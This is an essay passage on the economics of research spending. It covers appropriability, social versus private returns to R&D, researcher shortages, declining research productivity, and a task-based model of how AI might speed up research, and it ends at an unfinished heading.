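### What would tell the explanations apart?

It is hard to tell from ordinary company data whether profits, habit or cash determines research spending, because when a drug company has a success, its sales, cash and prospects all improve at about the same time. The useful cases are those in which only one of these changes.

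| Event | If expected profits decide | If a fixed share of sales decides | If cash decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new law lengthens patents on future inventions | Research rises at once | No change until sales rise | No change until cash arrives |
| A company wins a lawsuit over land it owns | No change | No change | Research rises |
| Sales of an old product jump for one year | No change | Research rises | Research rises |

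The lawsuit is the best test of whether a shortage of money limits research spending, because it brings in cash without changing sales or the prospects for research. The patent law is the best test of the profit model, because companies would have to act on money they had not yet earned. For public budgets, the test would be whether spending changes after elections or international rivalries when the benefits of research have not changed.

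National figures allow a cruder test of the sales rule. Business funding of American research rose by 0.84 percentage points as a share of GDP between 2012 and 2024. If every company had kept to a fixed percentage of sales, that rise must have come from growth in research-heavy industries. In 2005 those industries spent 7.7 percent of sales on research, and the rest spent 1.3 percent. At those rates, and assuming total sales are about equal to GDP, the research-heavy industries' share of all sales would have had to rise by about 13 percentage points in twelve years. That is a very large shift, so many companies probably raised their percentages as well. Figures for research and sales in each industry over the period would show how many did.

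## How much of research's value reaches those who pay for it?

In the profit model, companies do little research if they keep only a small fraction of the value of their ideas, even with no fixed limit on spending. Most rich countries spend 2 to 3.5 percent of their income on research. How far the model explains this depends on the size of that fraction and whether it changes.

### Why ideas are hard to sell

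The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that companies left to themselves will pay for too little basic research, because nobody can predict which industry will use the results. A company with one line of products will probably find that its discovery is useful mainly to someone else. Benjamin Jones (not the economist Charles Jones) and Summers give the example of Einstein's general relativity in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022). Taxi apps depend on satellite navigation, which depends on general relativity, but a taxi firm in 1915 would have had no reason to fund Einstein's work.

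Kenneth Arrow extended the argument to invention in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can't tell what an idea is worth until she knows it, and then she no longer needs to buy it. Inventors also cannot insure themselves against failure, since an insured inventor has less reason to try hard. Patents help, but letting one more person use an idea costs nothing, so any price that rewards the inventor also turns away some people who would have benefited.

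Patents are also weak protection in most industries. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business, who rated ways of protecting inventions on a scale from one to seven. Patents scored 4.3 on average for preventing copying of new products, compared with 5.4 for being first to market. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) surveyed 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories. They reported that secrecy and being early each effectively protected about half of their new products, while patents protected about a third. Patents were more effective for medicines and medical equipment. Many firms took out patents for reasons other than preventing copying, such as blocking rivals or avoiding lawsuits.

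A head start lasts only until rivals catch up, so in most industries the inventor's share of an idea's value probably shrinks quickly.

### Why companies might do too much research

Some research benefits a company more than it benefits society. Suppose a drug company spends $100 million on a medicine that is barely better than a competitor's older drug. The medicine earns $30 million a year, of which $28 million comes from patients who used to buy the older drug. The company's private return is 30 percent a year, but the social return is only about 2 percent, because most of the income previously went to the competitor.

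Races for the same invention also waste money. Suppose a patent is worth $120 million and costs $50 million to pursue. Two laboratories with equal chances of winning it can each expect $60 million, so both enter. Society then pays $100 million for an invention it could have had for $50 million, though perhaps a little later.

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) puts both problems into a growth model alongside the two main reasons for too little research: customers keep part of the value of new products, and later researchers build on earlier work for free. It finds that companies do too little research under nearly all plausible assumptions. The exceptions need both extreme duplication and very high interest rates. The value that customers keep is the largest single reason for the shortfall. These results depend on the model, so it helps to look at what happens to real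 companies when others do more research.

### Learning from neighbours and losing to rivals

*Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates the good and bad effects of other companies' research on a firm. It does this by using the fact that firms with similar technology often have different customers. If a firm does better when companies with similar technology do more research, it is probably learning from them. If it does worse when companies with the same customers do more research, they are probably taking its business.

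Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 listed American firms and data up to 2015. They judged how similar two firms' technology was by comparing their patents across 426 categories, and how much their markets overlapped by comparing their sales across industries. For each firm, they added up all the other firms' research twice, once giving more weight to firms with similar technology and once giving more weight to firms with overlapping markets.

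When the pool of research by firms with similar technology was 10 percent larger, a firm produced about 2.3 percent more with the same workers, equipment and research of its own. When the pool of research by its rivals was 10 percent larger, the firm's stock-market value was about 0.8 percent lower relative to its assets.

A boom in some technology could raise every firm's research and sales at once, which would look like firms learning from each other's research. To separate the two, Lucking and colleagues used changes in state and federal tax credits, which make research cheaper for reasons that have little to do with a technology's prospects. The estimated effect of similar firms' research on productivity remained, but the effect on market value fell by two-thirds, so shared booms probably explain part of the original effect.

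They then turned the estimates into returns. The median firm sold $2.345 a year for each dollar of research it had accumulated. If every firm raised its accumulated research by 1 percent, each would produce about 0.015 percent more because of its own research and 0.231 percent more because of the others' research. The social return is therefore:

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 0.577, or 57.7 cents a year per dollar.

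The firm that pays does not receive the 0.231. It does gain sales from rivals, which Lucking and colleagues put at 0.043, so its private return is:

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 0.136, or 13.6 cents a year per dollar.

About 10 of those 13.6 cents come from rivals' sales, and only 3.5 cents are new output. On these figures, companies do research largely to win customers from one another, and nearly all the benefit to society comes from other firms learning from it.

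Lucking and colleagues' calculation shows that the social return to research is about four times the private return, and both are gains per year. They describe this as $4 of social benefit for every $1 of research, which is a different claim. Bloom and colleagues' earlier sample gave a similar social return, 55.0 percent, and a higher private return, 20.7 percent.

The method wrongly assumes that all firms have the same sales, research and links with each other. It also misses much of the gain to consumers, unlisted or foreign firms, and inventors decades later, so the true social return could be higher.

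A more awkward objection is that firms may have paid for some of what looks like free learning. Companies license technology to each other, and a firm that does well after another's discovery may be paying royalties on it. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, collected data on such deals between listed American firms and found that the gap between social and private returns narrowed once they accounted for the deals.

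### Measuring the benefit from growth

Jones and Summers compare everything a country spends on research with all the growth in its income per person, so they don't need to trace who learned what from whom. That growth already nets out the business that firms take from each other.

Suppose a country with an income of $1,000 billion stops all research for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, which at the long-run American average of 2.7 percent is $27 billion. But every later discovery arrives a year late. If research is the source of the usual 1.8 percent growth, the country is $18 billion a year poorer for ever. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent loss of $18 billion a year is worth 18 ÷ 0.05, or $360 billion today. Allowing for growth in the economy multiplies the cost and the loss by the same factor, so the ratio stays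 the same:

benefit per dollar = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ research share = (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 = 13.3

On this calculation, each dollar of research brings society about $13. The figure rises to $33 at a discount rate of 2 percent and falls to $6.70 at 10 percent.

The method also addresses a common criticism of older studies, which often added up the benefits of the research behind one successful technology and so tended to leave out failures. It uses national research spending, which includes the money spent on failed projects.

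The baseline is still too generous in several ways, though a few corrections work in the opposite direction. The table shows the effect of each correction on its own.

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Net business investment also counts as a cost | $5.30 |
| All investment that raises capital per worker counts as a cost | $4.00 |
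| True growth is 0.65 points higher, because official inflation is too high | $18.10 |

The delay of 6.5 years is a weighted average of about three years for development, six for applied research and twenty for basic research. The investment rows matter more. A better chip is useless until someone builds a factory to make it and other firms buy machines that contain it, so research alone doesn't account for all the growth. Jones and Summers cautiously estimate a return of about $5 per dollar, and say that reasonable allowances for health and mismeasured inflation could raise it to $10 or $20.

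Some growth may need no research. Workers get better at their jobs with practice, and economists have long cited a Swedish ironworks at Horndal whose productivity rose without any formal investment. If half of growth needed no research, the most cautious figure in the table would fall from $4 to $2. If three-quarters needed none, it would fall to $1, and the benefits would only match the costs.

Comin's much lower estimate of what research adds to growth is a more serious challenge. Replacing 1.8 percentage points in the formula with his 0.2 means a dollar of research brings in about $1.50, and his upper limit of 0.5 gives $3.70. But he inferred his estimate partly from how little companies spend. They would also spend little if research were very valuable and most of the value went to other people, so his estimate can't settle how valuable research is.

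The American calculation also counts growth from foreign discoveries as a return on American research. The G7 countries share many of each other's discoveries, and for them together the cautious figure that counts all the extra capital is $4.30, slightly higher than the American one.

### What fraction do the payers keep?

William Nordhaus studied profits instead of research spending. If innovators kept much of the value of new technology, profits should be high when productivity grows fast. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he used data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of technological progress. Their share of the gain started at about 7 percent and shrank by about a fifth each year. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries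 and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction.

The 2 percent figure is probably too low to be the share of research's benefits that goes to whoever paid for it, though people often quote it that way. In the $1,000 billion economy above, a year's progress is worth $360 billion, and 2.2 percent of that is about $8 billion, but the country spends $27 billion a year on research. If companies paid for most of that research, as American companies now do, they would lose billions of dollars every year and presumably stop.

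Two features of the estimate may explain the mismatch. Nordhaus counts only profits above a normal return on investment, so his estimate may leave out income that just repays the cost of research. He also compares those profits with the value of all technological progress, including progress that nobody paid for.

Another estimate assumes free entry, under which companies earn about a dollar for each dollar they spend on research. The fraction of the benefit they keep is then roughly one divided by the total benefit per dollar. If that benefit is $5, they keep about 20 percent.

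| Source | Fraction kept by the payer |
|---|---|
| Nordhaus, from profits | 2% |
| Jones and Summers, $13.30 per dollar with free entry | 8% |
| Jones and Summers, $5 per dollar with free entry | 20% |
| Lucking and colleagues, private return divided by social return | 24% |
| Bloom and colleagues, private return divided by social return | 38% |

These figures differ widely, but even the highest is well below half. The last two are pushed up because they include income taken from rivals and leave out many distant beneficiaries, though missing some licensing income also pulls them down. A tenth to a third seems the most believable range for company research.

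### How far is spending below the best level?

If companies keep so little of the value of their research, a country might gain from doing much more of it. Research spending is at its best level when an extra dollar of it benefits society as much as an extra dollar of ordinary investment, such as a new factory.

Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, estimated how far research spending could rise before its social return fell to the return on ordinary capital. They took 7 percent as the return on ordinary capital and 30 percent as a cautious social return on research, since published estimates ran from 30 to over 100 percent. The social return falls as a country spends more of its income on research. If the return is inversely proportional to the share of income spent, that share can grow by a factor of 30 ÷ 7, or about 4.3, before the two returns are equal.

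The published version, *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998), estimates that the best level of research spending is at least two to four times the actual level. The lower end of that range is consistent with a higher return on ordinary capital of 14 percent, since a 30 percent return on research is a little over twice that. The analysis covers applied research by companies, and American businesses spent 2.54 percent of GDP on research of this kind in 2024. If the multiple still holds, the best level for that research alone would be about 5 to 10 percent of GDP.

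The weak point is the assumption about how quickly returns fall. The next projects may be much worse if companies are already doing the best ones, but Jones and Summers doubt this because companies choose projects by their private return, which is a poor guide to how much other people will learn from them. A project that barely breaks even may have spillovers as large as any other. Companies may also be bad at picking winners. Jones and Summers cite a study of a leading venture capital firm in which the partners' first scores for new companies had almost no relation to the companies' later performance.

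This argument is much more convincing for a modest increase in research than for a fourfold one, which would need far more researchers and good questions than any country now has.

### Research that governments pay for

Governments mostly give away the results of the research they pay for. The value of this research is hard to measure because governments often spend more on it when the economy is doing well or when a technology looks promising.

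In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Fieldhouse and Mertens classified every large change in the research funding of five US federal agencies since the Second World War. They then tracked productivity after the changes that did not seem to be a response to the state of the economy. Business productivity rose in the long run after increases in non-defence research funding. They estimated the return at 150 to 300 percent a year, and narrowed the range to 140 to 210 percent in a later version. The evidence for defence research was much weaker.

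The estimate of such a high return is based on a few dozen political decisions and on effects that take many years to appear, so the exact figure is uncertain. Other methods also suggest large benefits. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found that an extra $10 million for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, led to between two and three more patents by private companies. Arnaud Dyèvre (2024), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, estimated that publicly funded research does two to three times as much for other firms' productivity as privately funded research does.

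These results make it hard to argue that public research budgets are small because governments capture too little of the benefit. A government recovers part of the benefit through taxes, no matter who uses the discovery. If federal taxes take about 17 percent of GDP and a dollar of research raises GDP by $1.50 a year, the government gets back about 25 cents a year and recovers its dollar within about four years after the gains arrive. The long wait for those gains is a more likely reason that budgets are small.

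### A low share or a steady one?

The small share of research's value that companies capture does explain why their research spending is a low share of income. Suppose that ideas produce benefits worth 40 percent of GDP each year and their owners keep a quarter of that, or 10 percent of GDP. With the growth and interest rates in the previous section's example, research takes 3.3 percent of income. If the owners kept half, it would take 6.7 percent.

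By the same arithmetic, low appropriability can explain a steady research share only if the total value of ideas and the fraction kept by those who pay for the research are both steady. Lucking and colleagues have the best evidence on this. Using national figures, they estimate that the private return was about 15 percent in 1985 and 18 percent in 2015, while the social return fell from 64 to 61 percent. The fraction kept therefore rose from about 23 to 30 percent, a small change given the uncertainty in the estimates. An earlier draft, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen 2018), reported that the gap between social and private returns had widened, but it compared its own result with the 2013 estimate, which used a different sample of firms.

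The private return alone is weak evidence, because free entry would keep it near the cost of capital whether companies spent 1 percent of GDP on research or 5. The fraction of research's value that companies keep is more informative, and its rough stability is hard to reconcile with the growth in their research spending. American business funding of research rose from 1.29 percent of GDP in 1987 to 2.54 percent in 2024. If nothing else changed, a rise in the fraction kept from 23 to 30 percent would lift the 1987 figure only to about 1.7 percent. That happens to match the 2012 level, but most of the later increase came after the period the data cover.

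Nelson's and Arrow's arguments allow the fraction to differ between countries and over time. It depends on patent law, what a country makes and how long a head start lasts. Managers in both surveys rated being early above patents for new products, so if rivals learned to copy inventions (including new AI models) faster, companies could cut their research even as its value to everyone else rose.

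## Is the limit a shortage of researchers or of ideas?

Even a company that kept every dollar of value its research created would need people able to do the research and questions they could answer at a reasonable cost. If either is scarce, a bigger budget may produce little extra progress.

### When research money turns into higher pay

A country's research spending is roughly the number of its researchers multiplied by what each one costs. Romer (2001) uses this identity in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* to argue that a research subsidy cannot help every company hire more scientists if the country has a fixed number of them. Companies outbid one another until the extra money has all gone into salaries, so spending rises while the amount of research stays the same.

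How close the real market comes to this depends on how many more people take up research when pay rises. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of American households, with federal research spending between 1968 and 1994. Federal spending suits the test because it avoids a problem with tax credits, which is that companies may relabel other costs as research.

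During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending grew by 11 percent relative to GDP. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. If spending on physicists also grew by 11 percent, more than half of the increase went to higher pay rather than more research. Mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained too, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), while civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. A general rise in technical pay is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Some of the gain may still have come from government purchases of aircraft and missiles, since the factories that build them also need engineers.

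Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high, which would mean that roughly a quarter to a third of an extra federal dollar goes to higher pay for the same work. That money is a transfer from taxpayers to scientists, not a loss to society as a whole. The more serious harm is to companies without federal contracts, which have to pay more for their own engineers and may do less research as a result. This effect may be modest, because business funding of research barely rose as a share of GDP when federal funding shrank between 1964 and 1978, even though scientists should have become cheaper to hire.

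### Does the supply of researchers respond?

Scientists take so long to train that a study of the first few years after a boom will tend to find higher pay. Freeman and Salzman, who study the engineering workforce, describe how this delay can produce a cycle. When demand for engineers jumps, pay rises first. Higher pay attracts students, but they graduate years later, sometimes in such numbers that pay falls again and discourages the next group. Goolsbee accepted that subsidies may eventually draw more people into science, but thought raising everyone's pay was a roundabout way to do it.

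Romer doubted that American universities would allow even this slow response. They awarded no more undergraduate engineering degrees in 1995 than in 1981, despite the computer boom, although master's degrees in engineering rose by about 70 percent. Among white students, 21 percent started university planning to major in natural science or engineering, but only 13 percent of graduates had done so. Romer suspected that science departments kept their classes small by marking harshly. In a sample of selective universities, 54 percent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 percent in English. Students also had little idea what a science degree would earn them. Romer's research assistant applied to sixty leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and none of them told him what its graduates were paid. Seven of the ten business schools he tried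 told him at once.

Romer therefore advised the government to subsidize the training of scientists instead of the demand for them. In 2000, raising research spending by one percent of GDP meant another $100 billion a year. At $200,000 per worker, that would have required about 500,000 more people, when the country had a little over a million scientists and engineers in research. Romer suggested paying universities about $10,000 for each extra science graduate, up to 100,000 graduates a year, and offering students portable fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study. The most encouraging precedent was the United Kingdom, where the share of 24-year-olds with a science or engineering degree rose from 2.9 percent in 1975 to 8.5 percent by the late 1990s.

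Immigration adds researchers faster. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in science and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995. Foreigners accounted for around 70 percent of the increase, as their doctorates doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 while citizens' rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. Part of the increase was a response to new university research grants, not to pay, and many of the graduates ended up in temporary academic posts instead of company laboratories. Immigration also adds fewer researchers to the world than to the United States, since some of these people would have done research at home.

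Tax credits for companies also raise researchers' pay somewhat. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, followed Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004, while the government changed the terms of its credit. When the share of research wages covered by the credit rose by a tenth, say from 20 to 22 percent, research pay rose by about 2 percent in the short run and 2.4 percent in the long run. A shortage should ease as more people train, so the lasting effect suggests firms were also sharing the subsidy with their staff.

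When researchers are scarce, much of a sudden increase in spending can therefore go to higher pay instead of more research, particularly in a narrow field. The shortage is a much weaker limit over twenty years. It also doesn't hold down the research share of income, because higher pay for scientists raises that share.

### Price's limit

Even a perfectly responsive supply of researchers could not grow forever. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made this argument in 1963, in the book now published as *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*. He estimated that science had grown 100,000-fold in about three centuries, doubling every 15 to 18 years. This growth rate explains his best-known remark, that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived were still alive. If numbers double every 15 years and a career lasts 45, seven-eighths of all scientists must have started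 work in the last 45 years.

Price thought this growth would have to follow an S-shaped curve and level off. In a passage quoted in The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, he wrote that another hundredfold rise would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", and that they would cost twice as much money as the country had. At the old pace, that point was less than a century away.

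In the United States, the old pace of growth ended soon after Price wrote. Scientists and engineers in research rose from about 0.3 percent of the workforce in 1950 to 0.8 percent in the late 1960s, and Romer found no strong trend over the next three decades. But Price's argument doesn't specify the level at which the curve must flatten, and the limit it implies, like Charles Jones's similar one, is a long way off.

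### Are ideas getting harder to find?

More researchers help less if each of them achieves less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested an assumption in Romer's growth model, that a fixed number of researchers produces a fixed rate of growth. The Jones among them is Charles Jones, who had already questioned it. They define research productivity as follows:

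research productivity = yearly growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

If 100 researchers once raised crop yields by 2 percent a year and it now takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, so their figure reflects spending on equipment as well as on people.

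Between the 1930s and the 2000s, American research effort rose 23-fold by this measure while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell 41-fold. But national totals can mislead. If companies had spread their extra researchers over many new products, research on each product might have been as productive as before, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at single technologies.

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
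|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 14 |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 19 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of published clinical trials. Each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006.

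A country that spends a constant share of its income on research, such as 3 percent, can add researchers only about as fast as its workforce grows, perhaps 1 percent a year. That isn't enough to keep growth steady if research productivity falls faster. With productivity falling by 5 percent a year, the growth rate would shrink each year by about 4 percent of its previous level, so growth of 2 percent a year would fall to 1 percent in about 17 years.

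### What the critics say

Much of the argument is about how to measure research productivity. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, point out that the result depends on defining a constant flow of ideas as one that produces constant percentage growth. Suppose 100 researchers add two bushels per acre to corn yields every year. That is 2 percent growth when the yield is 100 bushels, but only 1 percent when it reaches 200. Research productivity has halved by the definition above, though the researchers still add two bushels a year. An OECD volume on AI in science describes the same dispute.

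The effect of counting absolute gains instead of percentage gains varies widely between cases. Corn yields roughly doubled over the period in the table, so counting bushels would halve the measured decline in output per researcher, from between 12-fold and 52-fold to between 6-fold and 26-fold. That is still a large decline. For chips, the change of measure reverses the result. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so the number each researcher adds has soared. For the whole economy, if productivity tripled over the period, the 41-fold fall becomes about 14-fold.

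Percentages are the better measure for judging whether incomes will keep growing at their usual rate, but they are less useful for explaining what companies spend. A one percent improvement is worth more money in a larger economy, so a company may pay for it even if it takes several times as many researchers as before.

The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey also stress the long delay between research and its results. This is a fair concern about productivity estimates for any single year, because today's harvest depends on experiments from decades ago. It matters less for the trend, because if research effort grows at a steady rate, a fixed delay changes the level of measured research productivity but not how quickly it falls.

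Dividing research spending by average graduate pay overstates the growth in research effort if research budgets push up researchers' pay faster than other graduates' pay, as Goolsbee found for physicists. But even an extra percentage point of growth in researchers' pay in every year since 1930 would only reduce the national decline in research productivity from 5.1 to 4.1 percent a year.

The objection that seems hardest to answer comes from company data. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that American firms now get more patents per unit of research than they used to. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has also stayed fairly steady over four decades, but the growth that patents do not account for has declined. On this view, research works as well as before, and something else is slowing firms' growth. Asterisk's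 *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly argues that good ideas may have become harder to sell.

Patents are a poor count of ideas, though, and a rise in patents per research dollar might only reflect more legal activity. The steady link between patents and productivity is some evidence against this, because worthless patents should have weakened it. Neither result explains away the chip and crop figures, which measure the technology itself. Ideas have probably become harder to find in many established fields, and part of the national slowdown probably has other causes. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, reports that a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund found falling research productivity outside the United States too.

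### Crowded fields and longer training

One reason for disappointing returns is that researchers duplicate each other's work. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 equally promising projects at random, without coordinating, they will cover about 63 of the projects on average. With 200 researchers they will cover about 87, so doubling the effort raises the number of discoveries by only about 37 percent.

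Real scientists talk to each other, and a growing economy offers new projects as well as new researchers, so the true loss from duplication is probably smaller. Growth economists usually represent this loss with an elasticity, the percentage change in progress that comes from a one percent change in researchers. At an elasticity of 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by 68 percent. The 23-fold rise in American research effort then counts as only about an 11-fold rise, and research productivity falls 19-fold instead of 41-fold, or by about 4 percent a year. Duplication can therefore explain a good part of the decline, but far from all of it.

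A slower problem is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, which Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that researchers can respond by studying for longer, which shortens their careers, or by specialising more narrowly, which means they need teams to do what one person once could. In his data, inventors have over time made their first inventions later, stuck to narrower fields and worked in larger teams. Specialisation and teamwork are also more common in fields with more to learn, but the age of first invention differs little between fields. This is probably because people entering a deep field choose a narrower piece of it, so they can start work at about the same age as everyone else.

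Jones (2005), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that the age at which Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors did their great work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. They started later and did not make up for it by doing more in later life. This is a small group of exceptional people, but if ordinary researchers lost six years of a forty-year career, the same number of people would do about 15 percent less research.

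The burden doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of papers. A better theory can replace many special cases, and few chemists now need to learn how their predecessors worked without computers. The figures for inventors suggest, though, that such simplifications have not kept up.

### What doubling the budget would buy

The made-up economy from earlier spends $30 billion a year on 100,000 researchers, or $300,000 each. Suppose the government and companies together double that to $60 billion, and half of the increase goes into higher pay. Then $15 billion pays for 50,000 more researchers at the old rate, and the other $15 billion adds $100,000 for each of the 150,000 researchers, bringing the cost to $400,000 each.

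| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| Cost per researcher | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Researchers | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Progress per year (before = 100) | 100 | 136 |

The last row uses the elasticity of 0.75, so 50 percent more researchers produce about 36 percent more progress. The first $30 billion bought 100 units of progress and the second bought 36, so each extra unit cost nearly three times as much. Research that comfortably pays for itself at the old budget might not do so at the new one, even for a funder who kept all of the benefit.

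The gain also fades unless the number of researchers keeps growing. If research productivity falls by 4 percent a year, the national rate of decline after allowing for duplication, progress drops back to its old rate in about seven and a half years. The country would still be better off than if it had never raised its budget, because progress would have slowed with 100,000 researchers too.

If the supply of researchers had time to catch up and pay fell back to $300,000, the same $60 billion would employ 200,000 people and produce 68 percent more progress. In this example, the shortage of researchers accounts for about half of the shortfall, and duplication for the other half.

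### Which of these limits could artificial researchers lift?

Cheap artificial researchers would ease a shortage of researchers more than a shortage of ideas. Romer considered the objection that a subsidy might buy more equipment even if it could not buy more scientists. He gave it little weight because salaries made up most research spending, and equipment only 5 to 7 percent of it in universities. Automated research labour would reverse those proportions, since laboratories would expand it by renting more computing power. The shortage could then move to computing. If chip factories and power companies cannot expand quickly, extra research money will raise the price of computing just as it once raised the pay of physicists.

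Copies of a program don't need to be trained separately, so the supply of researchers would respond to higher demand much faster. An AI system that has learned from the literature of many fields might also carry the burden of knowledge more easily than a person, though it would still lack what scientists know from practice and have never written down. Price's limit on the number of people would matter less, but his limit on money would remain, because no country can spend twice its income on research.

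Automating research could increase or reduce duplicated work. Copies of the same system may all choose the same project for the same reasons, which is worse than choosing at random. But one operator could give each copy a different project, which is hard to arrange among a hundred rival laboratories. Even well-coordinated copies may have to wait for the same physical experiment or other bottleneck.

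People have already made the easy discoveries, and artificial researchers could only make up for the added difficulty with more effort. If the cost of research halves, the same budget buys twice the effort, and at the national rate of decline in research productivity that advantage lasts about 14 years. A tenfold fall in cost would last about 45 years. These figures are overestimates, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. To keep growth steady on a fixed budget, the cost would have to keep falling by about 5 percent every year. And if Fort and colleagues are right that the problem lies in what happens after invention, a company could have many more new ideas without growing any faster.

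## How much research can AI do in place of people?

AI systems can relieve a shortage of researchers only as far as they can do researchers' work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) modelled how much AI would speed up a field if it did only part of that work. In a talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) said that AI's effect on a field depends on what share of the research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

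### Research as a set of tasks

The model treats a research project as a large number of tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code, running an experiment and checking the result. People can do all of these tasks, and machines can do some. The machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the most progress. It gives a task to a machine only if a dollar spent on the machine gets at least as much of the task done as a dollar spent on a person.

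Progress is an average of the work done on all the tasks, and the bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), sets the kind of average. If θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, and a laboratory can make up for neglecting one task by doing more of another. If θ is below zero, the tasks that get the least work matter most. If θ is −1, the average is the harmonic mean, which is also how to average a car's speeds over equal distances. A car that covers half a trip's distance at 30 miles an hour and the other half at 1,000 averages only 58.

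Let s be the share of tasks that machines do, and c their cost advantage, meaning how many times more work a dollar buys from machines than from people. Then:

machines' share of the budget = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × c^k), where k = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

When θ is −1, k is one half, so c^k is just the square root of c.

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year and AI does half the tasks at the same cost as people would, so c is 1. The formula gives AI half the budget, or $50 million. Now suppose AI becomes 100 times as cost-effective, so c is 100. If the laboratory keeps the same split, AI does 100 times as much work as before, people do the same amount, and progress only doubles. The laboratory does better by moving most of the AI money to people. The formula now gives AI 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 10), or about 9 percent of the budget. With $91 million, people do 1.8 times as much work as they did originally,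 and with $9 million, AI still does 18 times as much. Progress is then about 3.3 times the original rate.

Further improvement in AI adds little. Even if AI did its half of the tasks for free, the laboratory would still have only $100 million to spend on people. They would do twice as much work, and progress would reach 4 times the original rate. AI's share of the budget shrinks as it gets better at a fixed set of tasks.

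Letting AI do more of the tasks has a much larger effect. The table keeps θ at −1 and shows progress relative to a laboratory where people do everything.

| Share of tasks AI does | Progress if AI is 100 times as cost-effective | Progress if AI costs nothing | AI's share of the budget in the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 times | 4 times | 9% |
| 75% | 9.5 times | 16 times | 23% |
| 90% | 28 times | 100 times | 47% |
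| 99% | 84 times | 10,000 times | 91% |

Jones bases his own examples on current research spending, about two-thirds of which goes to salaries and the rest to machines, buildings and materials. If every existing research machine became infinitely productive, progress would rise 2.25-fold. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, because the others need telescopes or particle accelerators, progress would rise by 44 percent. If AI did all of the machines' tasks and a quarter of the tasks that people do now, infinitely well, progress could rise at most fourfold. If it did 90 percent of people's tasks, the limit would be 225-fold.

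Jones uses a tenfold acceleration as his benchmark for AI that transforms a field, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth about tenfold. With θ at −1, he finds that AI would have to take over roughly half of people's current tasks before a tenfold gain became possible. If it took over 80 percent of them, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now for a tenfold gain. These figures describe the initial jump, and progress would slow afterwards in any field where ideas get harder to find.

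### How strong are the bottlenecks?

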